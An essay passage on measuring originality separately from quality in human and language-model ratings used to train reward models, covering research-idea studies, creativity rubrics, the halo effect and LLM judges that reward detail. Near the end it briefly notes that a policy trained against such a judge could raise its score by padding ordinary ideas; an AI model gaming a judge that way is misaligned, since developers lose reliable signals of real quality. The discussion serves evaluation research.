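A research proposal, unlike a joke, can be carried out to see whether it works. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas or to review them without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall merit. They rated the model's ideas more novel than the human ones, 5.6 to 4.8, and perhaps slightly less feasible.

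The overall score correlated at about 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but below 0.1 with feasibility. Reviewers apparently judged proposals mainly by how interesting the results would be, and gave little thought to whether the work could be done. That is partly reasonable, since a feasible but pointless project deserves a low score. But a reward model trained on the overall scores would learn to weight novelty far more than feasibility, without anyone having chosen that weighting.

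In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out ideas from either the model or humans. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall merit. The model's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

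The fall in novelty ratings is more surprising than the change in expected effectiveness, because the results gave reviewers new evidence about effectiveness but did not change the idea's place in the literature. Reviewers of the finished papers had more detail to judge, and an idea that sounds new in outline may turn out to involve a familiar method. A novelty rating of a research proposal is therefore partly a prediction about the finished work, and a developer who trains on such ratings is rewarding ideas for sounding new.

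### A reward model for each researcher

Pooling ratings hides differences between reviewers, as with the three imaginary raters of the Moon story. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate reward model for each of five judges, using 2,000 machine-generated ideas for 400 real research requests. Three of the judges were language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two were PhD students.

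The language models scored each idea from 0 to 100 on novelty, significance, plausibility, feasibility, expected effectiveness and excitement. They scored novelty twice, once from memory and once with a literature review to consult, and Gu and colleagues added the seven scores to get the overall score. Novelty therefore makes up two of the seven scores by design, and the total can't show whether the models would have preferred the more novel idea if asked directly.

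The PhD students gave each idea a single rating, from −2 for strong dislike to 2 for strong liking. This rating records their preference but not how novel they thought the idea was. If the students had also scored novelty, and the language models had also given a direct preference, the dataset would show how much weight each judge gave to originality.

The reward models show that the judges' tastes differed. Given pairs of ideas that the second PhD student had rated differently, the reward model trained on that student's ratings picked the preferred idea 80% of the time. The one trained on the first student's ratings did so 75% of the time, and the one trained on Haiku's did so only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. Part of the gap between people and language models may come from the reward models' inputs, because only the reward models trained on language models' scores were also given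 the literature review.

The evidence for differences between the two students is weaker. On the first student's ratings, that student's own reward model beat the other student's by only 2 points, 77% to 75%. Gu and colleagues also used the same 80 requests to choose the best version of each reward model and to report its accuracy, which gives each model a small advantage on its own judge's ratings.

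They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to propose ideas. Another language model scored every proposal from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward was the taste score predicted by the researcher's reward model, minus a penalty of (4 − score) / 4 for each of these criteria and further penalties for length and bad formatting. A proposal that merely repackaged earlier work lost a full point, however high its predicted taste score.

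In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, the first student preferred the tailored model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the second in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. The evidence that the penalties mattered seems clearer. Terra preferred the fully trained model to one trained without the quality judge in 69 of 76 pairs. But removing the judge removed all five penalties, so the comparison doesn't show what the novelty penalty contributed.

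The quality judge's instructions are a good model for human raters too. They define novelty relative to the supplied literature review, so raters know what to compare an idea with, and they don't count differences only in name or application as novelty. They also tell the judge not to "let a flaw automatically reduce every score", and to lower several scores only if each reduction is separately justified.

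### Kinds of creativity in images

Developers can also divide originality into parts. For *CREward*, Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) asked five people with design training to compare pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. For each pair, they said which object was more creative in geometry, in material and in texture, and then which was more creative overall.

Rankings by geometry correlated with the overall ranking at 0.84, compared with 0.65 for rankings by material and 0.58 for rankings by texture. An unusual shape apparently makes a chair seem more creative than an unusual pattern does. But the designers agreed less about texture (0.46) than about geometry (0.71), and noise lowers correlations, so the true difference between the two may be smaller.

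A designer can use this scheme to see where an object's originality lies, but it doesn't rate whether the object is usable, such as whether someone could sit on a chair. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a language model's answers to the same questions. They acknowledge that it emphasises novelty over value and may give weak images high scores, so they recommend pairing it with a separate measure of value. The overall label doesn't provide one, because it measures overall creativity rather than overall preference.

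### An instruction that isolates originality

Most of the scales above don't tell raters how to separate novelty from quality. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) give the clearest guidance in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. They studied practical problems that people must solve with a few everyday objects, and asked five students to rank 30 solutions by novelty, defined as "how inventively each answer utilises the tools provided, even when some steps are ordinary".

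The guide then lists what to ignore: feasibility, safety, grammar, length and whether the solution obeys the problem's constraints. To make the ranking easier, it suggests first sorting the solutions into four tiers, each with an example.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-out original | A use the rater would never have imagined | Spinning toothbrush bristles in a drill to polish scratched glasses |
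| Clearly novel | A clever twist or combination beyond common hacks | Bending a coat hanger into a crank that links two broken fan blades |
| Slight twist | A mostly normal use with one inventive change | Taping a flashlight to a roller handle to paint a ceiling |
| Conventional | The textbook use | Cutting rope with a knife |

In the suggested procedure, raters skim the problem and the answer for the main goal, then look at how the answer uses each tool, paying attention to the verbs and skipping the elaboration. They pick out the one or two most unconventional uses and choose a tier based only on those. If they can't decide between two tiers, they choose the lower one. Finally, they rank the solutions within each tier by instinct.

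This guide is better than asking "How novel is this?" Raters judge only the best one or two uses, so a long answer doesn't gain credit for having many steps or lose it because most of them are routine. The examples show how much novelty each tier requires, so raters don't have to invent their own standard. The guide also excludes the properties most likely to interfere with novelty ratings. For example, a rater following it would put the drill idea in the top tier even though the drill might well ruin the glasses.

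Raters judge feasibility, safety and effectiveness with yes-or-no answers under a separate set of instructions, which in turn keep originality from influencing judgments of quality. Raters should call a solution infeasible only for clear reasons, such as the use of an object that isn't available, and not because it sounds complicated or weird. Under the guide, even an infeasible solution can count as effective if it would have solved the problem with the right materials.

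The novelty guide leaves some issues unresolved. It refers to "the tools provided" but also tells raters to ignore the constraints, so it is unclear how they should rate an ingenious use of a tool the person doesn't have. Ranking answers to different problems together favours answers to problems that leave more room for invention. What a rater "would never imagine" also depends on the rater, since a keen mechanic may have seen the coat-hanger crank before.

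Even with this much guidance, agreement was moderate. The correlations between pairs of students' rankings ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, with an average of about 0.49. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged the five rankings, which helps a good deal. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average,

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of raters and r the average correlation between them, five raters reach about 0.83. A training set with one novelty rating per response would have to make do with 0.49.

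The students never said which solution they liked best or would use, so their rankings can't show how much novelty affects an overall choice. Tan and colleagues also collected the novelty rankings and the feasibility judgments on separate samples of solutions, so the two can't be compared. The same people could rank one set of solutions by novelty and, on another day, by which they would rather use. This would fill both gaps with little extra work.

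## The halo effect in human ratings

Instructions like those of Tan and colleagues help only if people can judge one attribute without letting the others influence them. Psychologists have had reasons to doubt that they can for more than a century, and one of the earliest came from a study of literature.

Wells's *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit* (1907) describes how 20 people, mostly graduate students, ranked ten American authors for general merit and then for ten qualities, including originality. Wells noted that the raters tended to let an author's general position influence their rankings for particular qualities, especially ill-defined ones. They still distinguished between qualities, ranking Poe first for originality and last for wholesomeness.

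Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.64 with ratings of character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but such a close link between intelligence and physique is hard to believe.

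In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) define the effect as the influence of a "global evaluation" on evaluations of individual attributes. Researchers often use the term more broadly, to include the influence of one attribute on another, as when a factual error makes a story seem less original. Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak version of the effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people use their general impression to fill in what they don't know. A rater who can't tell whether a research idea is new might guess from how well the proposal reads. In the strong version, the impression changes judgments that people have enough information to make independently.

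To test the strong version, they showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. His accent also irritated far more of the students who saw the cold interview. Another 34 students watched the films without sound and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, so he probably hadn't looked very different.

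Most students denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. Developers therefore can't count on raters to notice or accurately report their own halo effect.

### How a general impression distorts a correlation

Ratings of originality and quality can rise together because the more original responses really are better, which psychologists call true halo, or because the raters created the correlation themselves, which is called illusory halo. William Cooper discussed both in a 1981 review titled "Ubiquitous Halo".

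A simple model shows how much difference illusory halo can make. Suppose each rating has three parts:

originality rating = true originality + general impression + noise

quality rating = true quality + general impression + noise

The same general impression goes into both ratings, while the noise is separate for each. Let true originality and true quality each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 and a correlation of −0.3, so that more original responses tend to be somewhat worse. The general impression has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, and neither has any connection with the true values. Then:

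variance of each rating = 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5

covariance of the two ratings = −0.3 + 1 = 0.7

observed correlation = 0.7 / 2.5 = 0.28

Covariance measures how much two scores move together. The general impression appears in both ratings, so it adds its whole variance to the covariance, while the separate noise adds nothing. A developer would conclude from these ratings that original responses tend to be better, when they actually tend to be worse. Only 40% of the variance in the originality ratings comes from originality, and another 40% comes from how much the rater liked the response overall. A reward model trained on the originality ratings would partly learn to predict that liking.

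More generally, if ρ is the true correlation, h the variance of the impression and e the variance of the noise,

observed correlation = (ρ + h) / (1 + h + e)

| True correlation | Observed with noise only | Observed with noise and a general impression |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.53 | 0.08 |
| −0.3 | −0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

In the last row, the observed correlation is lower than the true one even though the rater has a strong general impression, because noise weakens the correlation more than the impression strengthens it. Several studies have found this pattern, which Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) call negative halo error in *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*.

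The last column also covers a much narrower range than the first, so large real differences between sets of responses produce modest differences in the ratings. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people rated sets of videotapes. The true correlations between attributes varied widely across the sets, but only extreme differences reliably affected the correlations between ratings.

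### How researchers measure halo

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles on workplace ratings and found four ways of measuring halo, three of which follow. Many researchers correlated the attribute ratings and treated high correlations as a sign of halo. Others used factor analysis or the related principal component analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation in the ratings, and inferred strong halo if one dimension accounted for most of it. Some measured how much a rater's scores for one person varied across attributes, and took a narrow spread as evidence of halo. *Beyond reliability*, which assesses raters of simulated performances, still uses the spread and says there is no standard way to calculate halo.

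None of these measures can separate true halo from illusory halo. In the model above, an observed correlation of 0.4 could come from unrelated attributes and a strong general impression, or from a true correlation of 0.6 with the same amount of noise and no general impression. Factor analysis doesn't help, because it starts from the same correlations. A narrow spread may just mean that a response was about equally good in every respect.

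Saal and colleagues' fourth measure detects when a rater scores one person unusually high or low across all the attributes, compared with the other raters. Residual halo uses the same idea. Calculating it for text requires several raters to score each response on both originality and quality. The researcher subtracts the response's average score on each attribute from each rater's score, adjusts for how harsh or lenient that rater usually is on that attribute, and correlates the remainders for originality with those for quality.

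For example, suppose a story averages 2 for originality and 3 for quality, and a rater of typical severity gives it 3 and 4. The rater's residuals are both +1. If residuals for the two attributes tend to match across many stories and raters, the raters' reactions to individual stories are probably affecting both scores. In the simple model, residual halo is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, whatever the true correlation is, and it would be zero without a general impression.

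Residual halo misses any impression that all the raters share. If everyone finds a polished story more original than it is, its average originality score rises, and subtracting that average removes the shared error along with the real originality. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a 2026 review, similarly warns that high agreement may reflect shared bias rather than accuracy.

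Residual halo can also appear when a rater's judgment of one attribute hasn't influenced their judgment of the other. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a football player who likes hearty, muscular men and a drama student who likes witty, lean ones. Each will rate the same men high for both likability and looks, because the traits each rater likes tend to occur together. Similarly, a rater who has read little science fiction may find a time-travel story unusually original and also happen to love the genre.

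Landy and colleagues suggested in 1980 that researchers could control for halo by statistically removing the influence of a rating of general impression, a proposal that Barry Nathan and Nancy Tippins later investigated, according to the Center for Effective Organizations. In preference data, the overall label could serve as that rating, but it reflects real quality as well as halo. If original responses really are better, removing the label's influence from originality ratings would also remove some of the real differences in originality.

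Because of these problems, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review, called for a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied studies. Residual halo is still worth calculating for preference data because a high value is a reason to look more closely at the ratings, though a low value does not show that they are free of halo.

### Do originality ratings of text show halo?

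In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 people to rate texts by four language models from 1 to 7 on clarity, tone, prose quality, conciseness and originality. The texts were explanations of an economic concept, requests to a manager for a meeting, and comparisons of two holidays. One component accounted for 63.2% of the variance in the ratings, and Karim concluded that users see quality as one thing, probably because of the halo effect.

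The 63.2% figure is less decisive than it sounds. The largest component would account for about 20% of the variance even if the five scales were unrelated. If all five scales correlated equally at r, its share would be (1 + 4r) / 5, so 63.2% implies a typical correlation of about 0.54. Two scales with that correlation share only about 29% of their variance.

Some of that correlation may also come from some raters being more generous than others. Karim standardised each scale across the whole sample, which doesn't remove differences in generosity between participants. Karim also combined prose quality and originality into an aesthetic index, which correlated at 0.743 with an index of the other three scales. The regressions using these indices have 117 observations, one for each participant, so the correlation seems to be across people rather than texts. It could mean only that people who gave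 high scores on one index also gave them on the other. The four models also received similar ratings, and an email to a manager has little room for originality, so participants had few chances to show that they could tell the attributes apart.

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about ratings of stories, from correlations of similar size. The average Kendall correlation between its six criteria, which include surprise, was 0.41, and the paper describes the criteria as distinct aspects of storytelling. Kendall's measure compares how two scales rank pairs of stories and usually gives lower numbers than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed scores, 0.41 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.6, slightly above the typical value implied by Karim's data. Neither figure can show whether people merge the attributes. The lowest correlation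 in the story ratings, 0.16, was between surprise and relevance to the prompt, which suggests that raters could at least recognise when a surprising story was off topic.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts on six attributes. Originality correlated at 0.58 with creativity and 0.56 with attractiveness, which covered aesthetic appeal and how engaging the text was. The correlation with creativity is expected under most definitions. The correlation with attractiveness is more worrying for anyone who wants a separate originality score, but it may reflect a real relationship rather than a halo effect. Many of the texts are a single sentence, such as one comparing a memory to a flag of peace amid a riot of thoughts, and a fresh image may be most of what makes such a sentence attractive.

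The mixture of texts could have raised the correlations too. People wrote half of them, and GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote the other half. If the human texts were one standard deviation better on two attributes, the combined set would show a correlation of 0.2 even if the attributes were uncorrelated within each half. But a general impression that affected every scale equally should have raised all the correlations, and some were much lower. For example, creativity correlated at only 0.25 with elaboration and 0.29 with fluency. Modarres and colleagues treat the whole pattern as descriptive rather than as evidence about separate underlying qualities.

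Correlations between criteria also vary widely across other writing tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined human ratings from six tasks and found that most pairs of criteria correlated below 0.5. The highest correlation, 0.76, was between interestingness and enjoyability in dialogue, which have similar meanings. Ratings of whether a reply made sense correlated only weakly with most other criteria. These results support asking about originality directly, since a question about interest may mostly measure enjoyment.

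Other researchers look for halo with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the influence of the text, the criterion and the rater together:

log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = B − D − C − F

Here B is how good the text is, D is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, C is the rater's severity, and F is the difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k. Researchers can then check for raters whose scores are too similar across criteria. Researchers in Taiwan applied this model to ratings of creative products and found no sign that halo, severity or random rating had strongly influenced the scores.

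That result is encouraging, but the basic model gives each text a single value of B across all the criteria. If every rater lets polished writing raise every score, polished texts will get a higher B and the model may not reveal any bias in the raters. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, say that existing methods can't distinguish similar ratings caused by similar criteria from those caused by biased raters. Their model allows for both normal raters and raters with illusory halo. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, use a model of the same type. Even these models need some raters without halo for comparison, so a bias that everyone shares remains difficult to detect.

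### Confident answers seem more accurate

The clearest evidence of halo in ratings of language models comes from experiments that changed one attribute and measured the effect on another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked responses for ten kinds of error. Some of the responses were written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say that the responses contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make its facts less accurate, and the instructions told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

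Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid those instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers, checking carefully, found fewer. The researchers knew the hypothesis, so their checks are not a perfect standard. But both groups judged the same text, so even if cautious answers tend to contain different facts, that can't explain why one group found more errors and the other found fewer.

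Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality. Different groups of people rated the two, so the correlation can't have come from one person's general impression influencing both scores. Either assertive answers really were better, or the group rating quality gave higher scores to the same confident style that the other group rated as assertive.

Neither experiment measured originality, but the Japanese comedy ratings of Sakabe and colleagues include something close to the mismatched responses. Jokes borrowed from another topic got ordinary novelty scores even though raters found them irrelevant and unfunny. A strong halo effect should have lowered those novelty scores. It may have lowered them somewhat, because an irrelevant punchline is also unexpected, and raters with no halo effect might have scored it higher.

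A cleaner test would keep the idea the same and change only the quality. For example, researchers could show half the raters the Moon story with its factual error and the other half a corrected version. The correction doesn't make the story more original, so a rise in its originality score would directly measure the halo effect.

### Ways to reduce halo

The best remedy depends on whether raters' impressions are individual, such as one person's dislike of talking moons, or shared, such as a general preference for confident prose. The next table applies the simple model, with its true correlation of −0.3, to four ways of collecting ratings.

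| Who rates | Observed correlation if impressions are private | Observed correlation if everyone shares them |
|---|---|---|
| One person rates both attributes | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Five people rate both, and the scores are averages | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| One person rates originality, another rates quality | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Five people rate originality, five others rate quality | −0.23 | 0.33 |

When raters' impressions are private, using separate raters restores the correct sign of the estimate, and larger groups bring it closer to the truth. Separate raters make no difference when impressions are shared, and averaging makes the problem slightly worse because it removes noise but keeps the bias.

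Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, had six groups of raters score student essays. Four groups each scored a single attribute, a fifth scored several, and the sixth gave only an overall score. The researchers found evidence of illusory halo when one rater gave several scores to the same essay. But they could distinguish at most two underlying qualities in the attribute scores, so a developer who asks for five attributes may not get five different kinds of information.

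Having different people rate originality and quality costs more, because twice as many people must read each response. Developers also can't see how any one person weighs originality against quality, which they would need to know to build a reward model for an individual, as Gu and colleagues did for researchers.

It is cheaper to have the same people rate one attribute per pass, as Lloyd-Cox and colleagues did with novelty and usefulness. But raters still have to read everything twice, and they may remember what they thought the first time. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition that further separated the ratings by varying what crowdworkers saw. Those who rated quality saw each text beside the information it was meant to express, while those who rated naturalness saw only the text, so they couldn't mark it down for leaving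 something out.

If a developer knows what causes an impression, hiding the cause from raters can weaken the impression, even when the raters share it. To get originality ratings, the developer could replace each response with a plain summary of its main idea, so that fluent or confident writing has less influence. This would suit research proposals but work poorly for poems, where much of the originality is in the wording.

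Clear definitions should also help, since Wells noticed the problem mainly with ill-defined qualities. In *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment*, only one of five specially trained raters showed signs of halo when scoring essays on four criteria. But the abstract mentions no untrained group, so it is hard to know how much the training contributed.

The layout of the rating form matters too. In a large testing programme for narrative writing, researchers found that a typical scoring grid encouraged rating patterns that would normally be taken for halo. HelpSteer's raters used the same 0-to-4 scale for every attribute. Developers could instead give each attribute as many levels as raters can reliably distinguish, with an example for each, as Tan and colleagues did for their four tiers of novelty. Saal and colleagues also mention a 1949 finding that traits placed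 close together on a form tended to correlate more strongly, so developers could put the originality question on its own page, which would take almost no effort.

Detailed definitions take time to write and teach, and they can narrow what raters look for. Raters taught that originality means an unusual use of a tool may overlook an unusual choice of goal.

Developers can also use responses whose originality and quality clearly differ, such as accurate but clichéd answers or imaginative but poor ones, to train raters to separate the two attributes and to identify raters who can't. Given the results of *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, the differences should be large. But correlations in such a selected set are weak evidence about ordinary responses, as with the stationery products of Hattori and colleagues, so it is better to collect most of the data from typical responses.

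Rating times might eventually help find careless raters. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) proposes including the times that onscreen marking systems record in the analysis of halo. Many annotation tools could also record rating times without extra work from raters.

### The case for one combined question

All these remedies assume that separate scores are worth having. Kittel questioned this in the study mentioned earlier, which compared separate scales with a single scale for "original usefulness". The students rated ways of maintaining or improving health, which Kittel chose to vary widely in originality and feasibility.

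After rating, the students saw their own three highest-rated ideas and judged how much these deserved to be considered the most creative. Those who had used the combined scale were somewhat more satisfied, averaging 3.39 out of 5 compared with 3.09. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked directly whether their rating method was suitable.

The lower satisfaction with separate scores may come from how they were combined. Researchers often add the two scores, which can put a very useful but ordinary idea near the top. If Kittel added them to find the top three, a different rule might have produced a better list from the same ratings. With a combined scale, each student weighs usefulness and originality by a private rule that nobody can inspect or change.

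Students also agreed less when they used the combined scale. For ideas rated individually, the estimated reliability of one person's rating was 0.22 with the combined scale and 0.38 with separate scales. By the formula applied earlier to Tan and colleagues' rankings, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 14 raters with the combined scale and 7 with the separate ones. Each of those 7 must answer two questions, so both methods need about 14 answers per idea, but the combined scale needs twice as many people to read the ideas.

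This comparison probably makes the separate scales look better than they are. The degrees of freedom in Kittel's analysis show that it treated the originality and usefulness scores of the 28 ideas as 56 items. If raters generally scored the ideas higher on usefulness than on originality, that difference alone would make the raters appear more consistent. The choice of ideas also put the combined scale at a disadvantage. Many were high on one attribute and low on the other, and it is not obvious what "original usefulness" score such an idea should get.

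A combined question could still be useful alongside separate ones, as a check on the rule for combining the scores. If people rate certain ideas high for both originality and usefulness but low for original usefulness, the rule is missing something. A small sample would be enough, and different raters could answer the combined question so that it doesn't influence the separate scores.

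## Language models as judges of originality

Most remedies for the halo effect take people's time. A language-model judge is cheaper, and it can score each attribute in a fresh conversation that contains none of its earlier scores, which might make its originality ratings less affected by quality. In recent tests, some judges predicted a group's originality ratings better than a typical individual could, but their scores also depended on how detailed a response was and how good it was in other ways. It is unsettled whether language-model judges mix attributes more than people do.

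### What goes into the prompt

A basic prompt contains the response, a definition of originality and a scale. The definition can include aspects of quality, as it can with human raters. For *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same instructions as their human raters, which defined originality by uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. They also used CLAUS, a smaller language model that other researchers had trained on people's creativity ratings. Its built-in prompt is about how "surprising, creative, unexpected, or interesting" a use for an object is. A clever or interesting idea is usually a good one, so neither prompt is limited to originality.

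The number of points on the scale also matters. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) tested GPT-4 on news summaries and found that it agreed best with experts on a scale from 1 to 10. The average Kendall correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.34 for a five-point scale and 0.38 for a hundred-point one. On the hundred-point scale, the models they tested rarely scored a summary below 60 and often gave 90 or 95.

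A judge also needs something to compare the response with. Gu and colleagues supplied a literature review for judging research ideas, and Tan and colleagues had their judge compare solutions to practical problems two at a time.

Many prompts call for a short analysis before the score. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, compared this with asking for the score alone. For stories, the analysis raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.35 with Llama 3.3 70B, but only by 0.01 to 0.02 with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The analysis did not make the scores for one attribute less dependent on the others.

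### Agreement with people

Tan and colleagues tested their judge on the 30 solutions that five students had ranked by novelty. Its ranking correlated at 0.80 with the students' combined ranking. Any two students' rankings correlated at only about 0.49 on average, which implies that one student's ranking should correlate at about 0.62 with the combined ranking of the other four. The judge therefore probably matched the group's opinion better than a typical student did. With so few solutions, though, the judge's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

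*How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on undergraduates' solutions to design problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three experts with engineering training had rated each solution for originality, and the researchers combined those ratings into a reference score. Ratings from newly recruited people with science or engineering degrees correlated with that score at 0.44. Ratings from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now out of date, correlated with it at 0.60 and 0.67.

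Stories are harder for language models to judge. The three models in Li and Chaturvedi's comparison had average Kendall correlations of 0.29 to 0.35 with human ratings across six attributes, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini reached only 0.33. These figures are less bad than they look, because Kendall correlations tend to be lower than other correlation measures and people also disagree with each other about stories.

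To judge quality, Tan and colleagues used a more elaborate system. Three copies of GPT-4o examined the problem, the solution and the criterion, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the solution was feasible, safe or effective. The verdicts matched the majority of human annotators 84.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% when GPT-4o answered once without discussion. Individual annotators matched the majority 80% to 85% of the time, but these figures may be inflated because their own votes counted towards the majority. Tan and colleagues warn that such a judge may call a solution infeasible merely because it is unconventional, in which case originality would lower the quality score.

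Stureborg and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4 in 2024. They used perplexity to measure how unusual the wording of summaries was. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, compared with 6.4 for those that experts rated 5. For summaries rated 2, the averages were 8.2 for GPT-4 and 6.8 for the experts. GPT-4's coherence ratings were evidently tied more closely to predictable wording than the experts' were. If a developer uses one judge for both originality and quality, lower quality scores may therefore offset some of the credit given for originality.

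Asking the same judge several times makes its scores steadier but does not remove its biases. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays three times each. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, even though all 12 models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. Nobody rated the essays for originality, but a similar shift could affect any attribute. A developer who switches to a harsher judge halfway through a dataset might wrongly conclude that the later responses are less original.

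### When detail passes for originality

A judge that agrees reasonably well with people about human ideas may do worse with ideas from a language model. Domanti and colleagues examined 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork. Of these, 1,265 came from 81 Italian psychology students and the rest came from GPT-4o. Two trained people rated every idea for originality. The researchers then collected scores from GPT-4o, CLAUS and OCSAI. OCSAI is a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had tuned on human ratings.

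OCSAI's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 for the students' ideas but only 0.28 for all the ideas together. The second correlation is low partly because the human raters gave about 94% of the ideas a 2 out of 5, which left little variation to predict. But all three systems also rated GPT-4o's ideas above the students', which the human raters did not.

GPT-4o's ideas tended to be more detailed. To test whether this explained the preference, Domanti and colleagues cut every response down to its core idea and had the systems score it again. In one example they quote from earlier work, a model's proposal to fill a shoe with fine sand, pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks is cut to "Portable Zen Garden".

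| Rater | What it scored | GPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained people | Full response | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o | Full response | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |
| CLAUS | Full response | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| OCSAI | Full response | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
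| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |

With the detail removed, all three systems rated the more creative students highest, though OCSAI's result could be due to chance (p = 0.051). This comparison somewhat favours the students, because each system's own scores determined which half of them counted as more creative. In a fairer comparison of GPT-4o with all the students, assuming both halves contributed equally many ideas, trimming reversed the machine ideas' advantage when GPT-4o was the judge, eliminated it with CLAUS, and reduced it with OCSAI from about 0.21 points to 0.14. Domanti and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which OCSAI still rated machine ideas higher after the same trimming.

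A preference for detail explains more of this result than self-preference, the explanation researchers often give. CLAUS belongs to a different model family from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's ratings of its own ideas fell by 1.43 points once the detail was removed. Trimming can remove substance as well as padding, though. The toothpick rake, for example, may be the most original part of the Zen garden. The human raters saw the full responses and did not rate the machine's ideas higher on average, which suggests that most of the detail added little. They didn't rate the core ideas separately, so the study can't show how much detail influences people.

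For short, practical ideas, a developer could score each response with and without its detail and look closely at those whose originality score depends on it. Without this check, a policy trained with a language model judge could raise its score by describing ordinary ideas at greater length.

### Several scores in one answer

Asking a language model to score every attribute in one answer is cheaper, but each score can be influenced by the ones generated before it. When Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries for four attributes in one answer, its scores for coherence and for consistency with the article correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 in experts' ratings. They also varied the position of coherence in the list they gave GPT-3.5. The Kendall correlation between its coherence scores and those of experts was 0.40 when coherence came first, 0.39 when it came second, and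 0.36 to 0.37 when it came third or last. The loss is modest, but originality often comes near the end of a list of attributes, after helpfulness and correctness.

Both models are old, but Laverghetta and colleagues found equally extreme correlations in 2025. Their human raters and models scored each design solution for originality and for three facets of it: uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. Some raters first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5. The models scored every solution both with and without these examples.

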